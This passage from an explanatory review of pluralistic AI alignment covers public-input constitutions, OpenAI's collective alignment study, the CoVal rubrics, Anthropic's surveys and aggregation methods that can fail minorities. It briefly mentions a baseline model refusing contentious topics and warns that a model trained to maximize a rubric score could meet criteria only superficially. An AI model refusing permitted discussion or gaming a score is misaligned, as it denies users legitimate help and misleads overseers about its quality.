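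Developers can also use population data from outside surveys. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's public library, which shows how each ad's audience divided by age, gender and American state. For example, the model might predict which group an ad appealed to most, or rewrite the ad for another group. Pairs of regions that responded similarly to ads also tended to answer Pew's questions similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. On OpinionQA, their 13-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 for representativeness, compared with 84.3 for the Llama chat model it started from. The 70-billion-parameter model gained only about one point. An ad's audience also depends on whom the advertiser targeted, and adjusting for each group's size does not remove that effect. The model may therefore learn marketers' assumptions about people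 along with people's actual interests.

The human distribution can describe conversational style instead of opinions. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) matches the style of human replies separately for different languages, lengths and kinds of conversation, and reports more natural answers in English and Chinese.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Whether a model should match a distribution depends on its purpose. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

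| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Response to the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains both the cautious and the bold answer |
| Steerable | Answers from a specified perspective | Gives whichever answer fits the user or group named |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Is cautious 60% of the time and bold 40% of the time |

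In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. To find this range for a given question, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for answers, grouping similar ones, and polling again to learn which ones enough people consider reasonable. Population data then determine which views appear in the model's reply, but not how often the model endorses each one. This risks false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same space as a well-supported one, though stating how much support each view has would help. Researchers have begun training models directly to present several perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model.

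Steerable pluralism includes personal assistants and models that answer as members of a particular culture. DVMap mostly fits this category because it predicts one answer for each described person. Somebody has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and broad group labels can lead to stereotypes.

Matching a distribution makes the most sense for pilot surveys and, as Sorensen and colleagues add, for simulating societies. It is also useful in an assistant that has to predict what a new user wants. If the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants the cautious answer, it should perhaps ask, but at 98% it will go ahead.

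Matching the distribution of public opinion is a poor goal for the advice itself. If people want the answer that suits them, the calculation for DVMap applies again, and random answers in the right proportions suit 52% of users, while always giving the cautious answer suits 60%. Random answers sometimes serve the minority, but which users benefit is down to chance. Explaining both answers, or finding out which one the user wants, would serve more people. Matching would also reproduce the public's factual mistakes along with its harmful opinions.

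Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best reply fundamentally conflicts with covering the full range of replies. If so, developers may need one model to estimate how opinion is distributed and another, informed by those estimates, to talk to users.

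## How have AI developers used public opinion to set rules of behaviour?

Preference training stores public opinion in a model's parameters, where nobody can read it. A developer can instead use public opinion to write rules in ordinary language and train the model to follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the choices of raters. Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the public about how their models should behave. Readers can use the companies' reports to trace part of the process from an opinion to a rule, and occasionally all of it.

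### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution using a method called Constitutional AI. The model judges answers against the constitution's principles, which replaces much of the work of human raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

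The researchers used a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who would match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match it on race because the company's tools did not track race. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started the list with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible, and 275 remained. For example, they removed "The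 AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything.

To choose among the rest, the researchers first grouped participants by how they had voted. This produced two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

Suppose the larger group has 65% of the participants. If 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it has 89% support overall but a GAC of only 0.69. If 86% of each group agree with a second statement, it has less support overall but a higher GAC, 0.74. Only the second statement would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. "Pass / Unsure" votes lowered a statement's score as much as disagreement did, since the formula counts only agreement.

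This process protected the smaller group more than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests when it calls the process a kind of majority rule. A statement needed about 85% agreement in each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other. But the protection applied only to the two groups that the clustering found. A religious minority whose members were spread across both groups could not block a statement in the same way. The formula also becomes stricter as the number of groups rises. With four groups, 85% agreement in each gives a GAC of just 0.52.

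Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 ideas too. They matched the number to keep the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk of training going wrong, so the cut-off did not represent any particular standard of consensus. If Anthropic's document had been longer, less popular statements would have been included. The researchers then merged similar statements by hand, which left a public constitution of 75 clauses.

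Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. The two performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotyping test. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the standard model refused to answer.

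It is hard to say how much of this was due to the public's values. The standard constitution was repetitive (the word "harmless" appears six times), while the researchers had removed repetition from the public one, so the documents differed in emphasis and style as well as content. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the model's behaviour matched what the public wanted. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

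Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of this research, according to the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications", but acknowledged that these studies did not reflect broad perspectives. A fuller study followed in August.

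OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers, most of which it designed to reflect different views of how a chatbot should respond.

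To find out whether these rankings agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, read the document and rank the same answers by it. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

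The 80% figure is weaker evidence for the Model Spec than it appears. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%. More importantly, earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the ranker applied the rules, as OpenAI acknowledges. Where the Model Spec is vague, the ranker may have ranked answers by what people generally like, which would raise its agreement with the participants without showing that the written rules match their views. Rankings by people who know the rules well would have been a better test, but OpenAI says its staff could not produce the hundreds of thousands needed.

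OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read the responses of a much larger sample.

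OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules with higher authority, meaning those that users and developers cannot override.

### What happened to the proposals

The best-documented change concerns political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and explicitly covers any topic, politician or party, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study.

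OpenAI kept this promise, and its *Model Spec* (2025) included the new wording by 27 October, two months after the study. Users cannot override this rule, and OpenAI had said that it was less likely to change rules of this kind. But the edit clarified what the rule already allowed and left the prohibition intact.

Many participants favoured letting the chatbot write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of individualized targeting on a large scale. In an example in the October version, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should decline to tailor its persuasion to him and instead offer relevant information and the general case for the other candidate. Otherwise, anybody could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they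 wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibits individualized campaign messages, even if a human reviews them first.

A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but needed more research and product work, so it deferred the change. Two months later, according to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow adult content, with precautions for younger users, as a way of treating adults as adults. By March 2026 the company had backed away from it. Experts quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) pointed to public pressure over child safety and mental health, and to a reluctance to worry investors.

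Public opinion may have supported both sides here. Participants ranked answers one prompt at a time. As an example of this design's weakness, OpenAI said that they judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots. Some might have changed their minds if asked about the whole policy.

These cases suggest that public input had more effect when it called for smaller changes. But three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have made other clarifications that attracted less attention. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) concludes that OpenAI, rather than the people it surveyed, had the final say.

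Surveys are only one of several influences on OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that most updates come from public feedback, problems found in development, policy changes, and new capabilities or products. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further update on 18 December 2025.

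A new rule does not immediately change how a model behaves. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and accepts that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. GPT-4.1 predates OpenAI's rewording of that rule, so the result does not show whether the rewording helped, and OpenAI's study did not test this either. OpenAI has since published its own tests for the Model Spec and reports that newer models comply better.

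### CoVal: recording the reasons for a preference

A ranking shows which answer somebody preferred but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presented a dataset of participants' reasons from the same OpenAI study. After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria that an answer might meet, such as giving both sides of an argument, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants never saw.

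After using language models to filter out unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The list of criteria for a prompt is called a rubric. The full version of the dataset, CoVal-full, keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. It scores an answer by adding up the criteria that the answer meets:

score = Σⱼ sⱼ × r̄ⱼ × nⱼ^(1/4) / (highest achievable total),

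where sⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, r̄ⱼ is the criterion's average rating and nⱼ is the number of people who rated it.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria. Sixteen people rate "present both sides" 8 on average, and the same people rate "take a one-sided stance" −6 on average. One participant writes "mention the history" and rates it 10. Each average is multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, which is 2 for sixteen people and 1 for one person. The criteria are therefore worth 16, −12 and 10 points, and the highest achievable total is 26. An answer that presents both sides and mentions the history scores all 26 points, or 100%. One that presents both sides but then firmly takes one of them scores 4 out of 26, or 15%.

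The fourth root gives individuals a lot of influence, because sixteen people count only twice as much as one. The participant who wrote "mention the history" would outweigh sixteen people who gave another criterion an average of 4. This keeps unusual requests from disappearing, but nobody asked the other participants whether they agreed with those requests.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For 140 of the prompts, the participants ranked three answers: the crowd's original favourite, a version of it rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

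The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged people's rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt, the scores put 75% to 76% of pairs in the same order as the crowd. The two results are compatible, because people disagree with one another. If every pair of answers divided people 70–30, a score that identified the crowd's favourite three times out of four would match

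0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

of individual choices. Even a perfect prediction of the crowd's favourite would match only 70%.

The scores matched the crowd's order less often for the four answers in the original study, at 61% of pairs with the full rubrics and 58% with a shorter version. This is surprising because the participants wrote the criteria after reading those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. The difference may be because two of the three new answers were attempts to improve the third, and one of them used the rubric. Choosing between such versions may be easier than choosing between answers that express different values. For contested questions, which are the reason for consulting the public, 58% to 61% may be the more realistic figure.

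### What the shorter version leaves out

The shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are supposed to be compatible. A language model helps merge duplicates and rewrite prohibitions as positive instructions, and people review the result. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. The two versions order about 90% of the pairs of answers in the validation study the same way, so ranking answers with the shorter one loses little.

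The core rubric omits much of the disagreement recorded in the full rubric. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Under the full rubric, the model should state a clear moral objection, but also keep a neutral tone instead of scolding. The core rubric includes neither requirement. Under it, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, give the business case for women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full rubric includes requests both to avoid religious commentary and to explain the Islamic context, and the core rubric omits both.

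A developer who saw only the core rubrics would think people agreed more than they did. Some conflicts remain even after pruning. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, the model should, under the core rubric, avoid personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would regard that affirmation as an opinion.

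Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research. When they used it to compare versions of GPT-5, the models that reason before answering met more of the criteria. They warn against training a model to maximize the score, because it could learn to meet the criteria only superficially or pick up the participants' biases. They do not report that OpenAI has used CoVal to change a rule or train a released model.

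### Anthropic's surveys of 2026

Anthropic has since collected opinions on a much larger scale, but with broader questions. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Researchers set the study's goals, Claude drafted the questions, and the researchers finalized them.

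The interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and what worried them. Claude then sorted the replies into categories. The most common wish was to do better work (18.8%), and the most common worry was unreliability (26.7%). The results describe a keen subset of users, since these people had chosen to use Claude and volunteered for an interview. Anthropic notes that asking about hopes first may also have made the replies more positive.

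In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 or over in the United States and Puerto Rico. The polling company YouGov drew the respondents from its online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas for each state. Anthropic weighted the answers to census figures for state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17 and marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. They also answered questions about AI at work and about regulation. Curing diseases was the most popular hope (48%), and job loss was the most common fear (64%).

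The Public Record is a much better basis for a prior over Americans because it includes people who do not use AI. However, YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the 0.6-point national margin of error understates the uncertainty.

In the interviews, 22.3% of people mentioned worries about jobs or the economy, compared with 64% in the Public Record. Claude users may be less worried than the public. Within the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day feared job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. But people also mark more worries on a list than they think of unprompted, so the gap between the surveys does not show how much users and the public differ.

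Neither publication identifies a rule or a training decision that changed as a result. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and that they reinforced the importance of existing work and led to a further study of users' wellbeing. The Public Record report mentions policy proposals relevant to the findings, but doesn't say that the findings prompted them. This is partly because the questions weren't about specific behaviour. In the Public Record, 56% of people feared that AI would leave them unable to think for themselves. One developer might respond by having its chatbot give students hints before answers, and another by adding an optional study mode. To choose between these, a developer would have to ask people about the behaviour itself, as OpenAI did.

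### Who controlled the questions and the result

The projects gave the public different amounts of control at each stage:

| Project | Who chose the questions | Who took part | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Mostly participants, with 21 initial statements from researchers | 1,002 US adults familiar with AI | Participants' votes, under a formula and cut-off set by researchers |
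| Collective alignment | OpenAI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI's internal review |
| CoVal | OpenAI, with optional criteria from participants | The same people, plus a validation group | No rule reported |
| 81,000 interviews | Anthropic, with Claude's help | Claude users who volunteered | No rule reported |
| Public Record | Anthropic | 51,993 members of a US panel | No rule reported |

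The oldest of these projects gave participants the most power, because they could raise subjects the developer had not thought of and their votes determined what went into the document. It was also an experiment with a separate model, so Anthropic risked little by accepting the result. OpenAI consulted people about the rules for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and kept the decision for itself. Anthropic's own survey suggests this arrangement is unpopular. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

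Choosing the questions can matter as much as making the decision. OpenAI drew its prompts from parts of the Model Spec that it already considered subjective, so participants had little opportunity to object to anything else. OpenAI also didn't show participants the wording it eventually proposed, and it accepts that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Asking them would have been fairly easy, since 685 of them came back for the CoVal validation study.

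## How can an aggregate misrepresent minorities and people missing from the data?

A value-distribution prior can fail a group in three ways. The survey may not reach the group's members. The estimate may pull their opinions towards everybody else's. Even with perfect estimates, the aggregation rule, which turns people's differing preferences into one decision, may let the majority win almost every dispute. Each failure needs its own remedy, because a fairer aggregation rule still leaves out people nobody interviewed, and a majority can outvote a minority even when the survey is good.

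### People outside the survey

Gallup defines coverage error as the error that arises when part of a population has no chance of selection. The people left out often live very differently from those interviewed. According to the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, the sixth round of Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion in African countries, excluded people in areas of armed conflict or natural disaster, in national parks and game reserves, and in institutions. Participants also had to be citizens of voting age who could do the interview in the national language or a local one with a translation.

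The World Values Survey requires its samples to represent at least 95% of a country's adults, but national teams may leave out regions with less than 1–3% of the population for practical reasons, according to WVS Indonesia, the survey's Indonesian website. If an ethnic or religious minority is concentrated in such a region, most of its members may be missing. Age limits exclude many more people. For rounds up to 2008, the survey had to cover residents aged 18 to 85, according to the catalogue of the IHSN, a network for household surveys. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Guatemala* describes a survey of people over 15, which reduced the population it represented from 14.9 million to 9.9 million. Many children use chatbots, so leaving them out is less reasonable when aligning AI than in a poll about politics.

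Survey data also leave out whole countries. The joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study covers 92 countries and regions, fewer than half of the world's total. Studies of how chatbots should behave draw on narrower groups. PRISM and OpenAI's collective alignment study included only people who knew English, and the public constitution came from people already familiar with generative AI.

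People can also take part in a survey and still go unrecorded. If a question asks how a chatbot should discuss medicine and offers only "cautious" and "bold", a person who thinks chatbots shouldn't discuss medicine at all must choose an answer they don't believe or skip the question, and analysts often drop skipped questions. Background questions have the same problem, so the researchers behind the public constitution could not match their sample on race. Simulation can lose more categories, since some answers that many real people chose never appeared in Morris and Leff's simulated data.

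Weighting cannot correct for a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. Analysts can merge the group with a similar one or predict its answers from a model, but both methods substitute other people's opinions for the group's own.

A national estimate can be precise even when the survey provides no information about the people it missed. Suppose a survey covers 95% of adults, and 60% of them support a rule for chatbots. Depending on what the missing 5% think, national support is between 57% and 62%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But support among the missing people could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

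### Small groups and the pull of the average

Partial pooling can make small groups look more typical than they are, as Si warned, and the effect can be large. Suppose 80% of a group's respondents support a rule, compared with 40% of the whole sample. Individual answers have a variance of 0.25, and the variance between groups' true averages is 0.01. By the partial-pooling formula, the sample average then counts 25/n times as much as the group's own average, where n is the number of respondents from the group:

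| Respondents from the group | Weight on the group's own answers | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 51% |
| 25 | 50% | 60% |
| 50 | 67% | 67% |
| 200 | 89% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 79% |

A group that makes up 1% of the population will have about 10 members in a random sample of 1,000 people, and the sample would have to grow to 20,000 to include 200. With 10 respondents, a four-to-one majority becomes an almost even split, and with eight it becomes a narrow minority.

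The formula is working correctly. A between-group variance of 0.01 means that groups usually lie within about 10 points of the average, so a group 40 points away is very unusual, and the model treats much of the difference as sampling error. Pooling this way makes estimates more accurate on average and for most groups, but less accurate for the groups whose values differ most from everyone else's. If true support in a group is 45%, the raw average of 10 respondents will typically miss by about 16 points and the pooled estimate by about 6. If true support is 80%, the raw average will typically miss by 13 points and the pooled estimate by 29.

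Summaries of written opinions can also misrepresent minorities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhu and co-authors that summaries written by language models systematically underrepresent minority views. The order of the contributions also affected the summaries.

### Differences within a group

Even an accurate average can mislead a developer about a group's members. If 80% of a group support a rule, an assistant that treats every member as a supporter will be wrong about one in five of them.

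Language models tend to underestimate differences between people in the same group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found that simulated answers were less diverse than human ones for every demographic group and type of question it tested. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the General Social Survey, but 60–69% in simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

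*When Synthetic Users Fail* presents this as the opposite of flattening, but the two findings are compatible. The share of variation that group membership explains is

(variance between groups) / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

Suppose the real variance is 1 between groups and 9 within them, so group membership explains 10% of the total variance. If a model gets the gaps between groups exactly right but reduces the variance within them to 0.5, membership explains 67%. A model can therefore seem to exaggerate group differences when its only mistake is making the members of each group too alike.

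Demographic groups are also a poor guide to who is in a minority. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that their quotas are imperfect proxies for values, so even a panel that meets every quota may lack important viewpoints. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a person can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once, and a model trained on majority preferences will then suit that person badly on all three. If each preference splits people 70–30 and the three are independent, about 66% of people are in at least one minority and about 3% are in all three.

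Combining predictions in a better way does little to correct errors in the predictions themselves. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict each American National Election Studies respondent's vote five times, then compared taking the majority of the five predictions with averaging them. For a Llama model, the choice of method changed the error for the worst-predicted group by at most 1.4 points. With either method, the model's predicted gap between men and women was 2.3 to 2.9 times the real one. The method made little difference because a model that predicts a voter's choice incorrectly usually does so in most of its runs.

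### Averaging moral preferences

Suppose that a developer has overcome these problems and knows everybody's preferences exactly. It still has to combine them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. They estimated how much weight each visitor gave to 23 features of an outcome, then averaged the weights:

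β̄ = (1/N) × Σ βᵢ,

where βᵢ is visitor i's list of weights and N is the number of visitors. In a new dilemma, the system scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average model's choice with the winner of a vote among the visitors' individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. But the individual models were rough, because each visitor had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with known preferences, models fitted to 30 choices per person picked the correct winner only 84.3% of the time.

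They also proved that, once the preferences are in this form, all the common voting rules accept the same winner. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the average describes a single typical voter whose choices vary at random, so there are no separate groups for different voting rules to treat differently. The 98.2% figure doesn't show how minorities fare either, since a vote can go against the same people every time.

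*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this averaging affects a minority. In its model, the population has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows, φ degrees, measures how much the groups disagree. If the options vary evenly in every direction, the groups disagree on a fraction φ/180 of choices, which is half at 90 degrees and 83% at 150 degrees.

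The system's arrow points in the direction of the weighted average. If the minority's share of the population is α, the average lies at an angle ψ from the majority's arrow, where

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputes. For a 30% minority at 90 degrees, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7, so ψ is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%. At 150 degrees, tan ψ is 0.15/0.44, ψ is 18.8 degrees and the minority wins about 13%:

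| Angle between the groups | Share of choices in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority's share of wins is always below 30%, though at 30 degrees it rounds to 30%. This is because the average lies on the straight line between the tips of the two arrows, 30% of the way from the majority's tip. The ends of that line are farther from the arrows' starting point than its middle is, so the first 30% of the line covers less than 30% of the angle. The difference grows as the angle widens, so a minority loses the largest share of disputes when it disagrees with the majority most.

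The exact figures assume arrows of equal length. In Noothigattu and colleagues' data, a person whose choices follow their weights more consistently has a longer arrow and so more influence on the average. People with strong, consistent convictions would therefore have more say than people who see both sides. If the minority's arrow were twice as long as the majority's, a 30% minority at 90 degrees would win 45% of disputes.

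### Reporting preferences strategically

The minority does even worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues look for an equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. They prove that one exists if the angle between the groups' true preferences is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

which is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority. In every such equilibrium, the majority wins all the disputes.

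The majority does this by overcompensating. When the groups are at 90 degrees, it can report an arrow tilted about 25 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's, so that the average lines up exactly with its true preferences. The minority is too small to do the same. Even if the majority reports honestly, a 30% minority can raise its share of wins by misreporting only from 26% to 28% at 90 degrees, or from 13% to 17% at 150 degrees. Above the 155-degree limit, no stable pair of reports exists.

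Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people would not need to coordinate if they knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to work this out, because their answers would not control real cars. A public vote that determined a chatbot's rules would give organized groups a much stronger motive.

Some aggregation rules, such as taking the median of each weight instead of the average, remove the motive for any one person to exaggerate. But if there are two groups and everyone within a group gives the same weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority has no influence on the result even if everyone is honest.

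### What each remedy guarantees

The main remedies protect minorities in different ways:

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | More precise estimates for the chosen groups | Extra interviews, and somebody must choose the groups in advance |
| Worst-group training | The best achievable result for whichever group is worst off | Possibly large losses for everybody else |
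| Proportional alignment | An answer appears at least a certain fraction as often as people rank it first | Fewer people get the answer they prefer |
| Collective consent | A large enough group can block options it strongly objects to | A smaller choice of options, and sometimes none |
| Rights | Protection whatever the group's size | Somebody must decide what the rights are |

Oversampling means deliberately interviewing more members of a small group than its share of the population calls for. In the pooling example, recruiting 200 members instead of 10 would raise the group's estimate from 51% to 76%. The developer can give each of these members less weight when calculating national figures, so that oversampling does not bias the national estimate.

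An experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that oversampling a minority could help a reward model predict that minority's choices. The researchers trained reward models on choices by two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, in varying proportions. With ten majority users for every minority user, the reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. With equal numbers, it predicted 66.8% and 70.4%. In a population that was split ten to one, training on equal numbers would reduce overall accuracy from about 69% to 67% and raise accuracy for the minority by 28 percentage points.

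That is a small loss for a large improvement, but it comes from giving each minority user ten times the influence of a majority user. If the developer weighted the groups back to their true sizes, as a pollster would, the majority would dominate again. Oversampling gives a developer better information about a group, but the developer still has to decide how much weight the group should get.

### Training for the worst-off group

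MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, ignores the size of groups when it trains the language model. It first sorts users into groups by their choices. Each user joins the group whose reward model best predicts what they chose, the method retrains each reward model on its new members, and the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model π to maximize

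min over groups u of [average reward of π to group u] − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where the last term is the usual KL penalty. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the minority group, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's in 56–60% of comparisons, while ordinary RLHF trained on ten majority users for every minority user did so in 45–46%. The majority also did slightly better with MaxMin. However, the MaxMin models seem to have been trained on equal numbers from both groups. When ordinary RLHF was also trained on equal numbers, MaxMin's advantage for the minority group was only 2 to 8 points, on a test of 50 prompts.

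Equal numbers matter because the method has to learn what the minority wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority poorly unless that minority supplies about 20% of the data. Their alternative assumes that the groups share some values. It learns a set of shared traits from everyone's choices, and uses each group's own choices only to learn how much that group cares about each trait.

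In a test on mathematics problems, a simulated majority preferred brief answers and a minority preferred step-by-step explanations. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, its average score was 0.137 with MaxMin and 0.288 with shared traits. Perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences would have given 0.415. When the minority supplied 15% or 20%, it did worse with shared traits than with MaxMin (0.277 against 0.317 at 15%, and 0.270 against 0.296 at 20%). Using the majority's data helps when a group has little data of its own, but it can distort the estimate once the group has enough.

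*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also reports that learning a separate reward for each group narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment.

Worst-group training can give an extreme group too much power. Suppose a model could follow policy X, which 99% of people score at 10 and the other 1% at 1, or policy Y, which the 99% score at 3 and the 1% at 2. Worst-group training maximizes the lowest score, so it selects Y. Each member of the small group gains one point and everybody else loses seven. If a group dislikes every answer that most people would accept, it will always be the worst off, and the training will keep favouring it. A group could also pretend to dislike those answers. Feffer and colleagues warn that a related method, which minimizes the largest regret of any group, may be vulnerable to strategic voting by subgroups.

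It is also unclear what it means for one group's reward to be lower than another's. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would not change that group's predicted choices, but could change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore cannot identify the worst-off group from people's choices alone, and needs another way to put the groups on a common scale.

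### Giving groups influence in proportion to their size

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues consider it the only rule they discuss that solves all the problems with averaging. They also cite the objections that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

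Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try something similar for preference training in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Preference training can turn a modest majority into near certainty, as the earlier 60–40 calculation showed. They want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. This is difficult because raters usually compare two answers at a time, and such comparisons do not fully reveal anyone's first choice.

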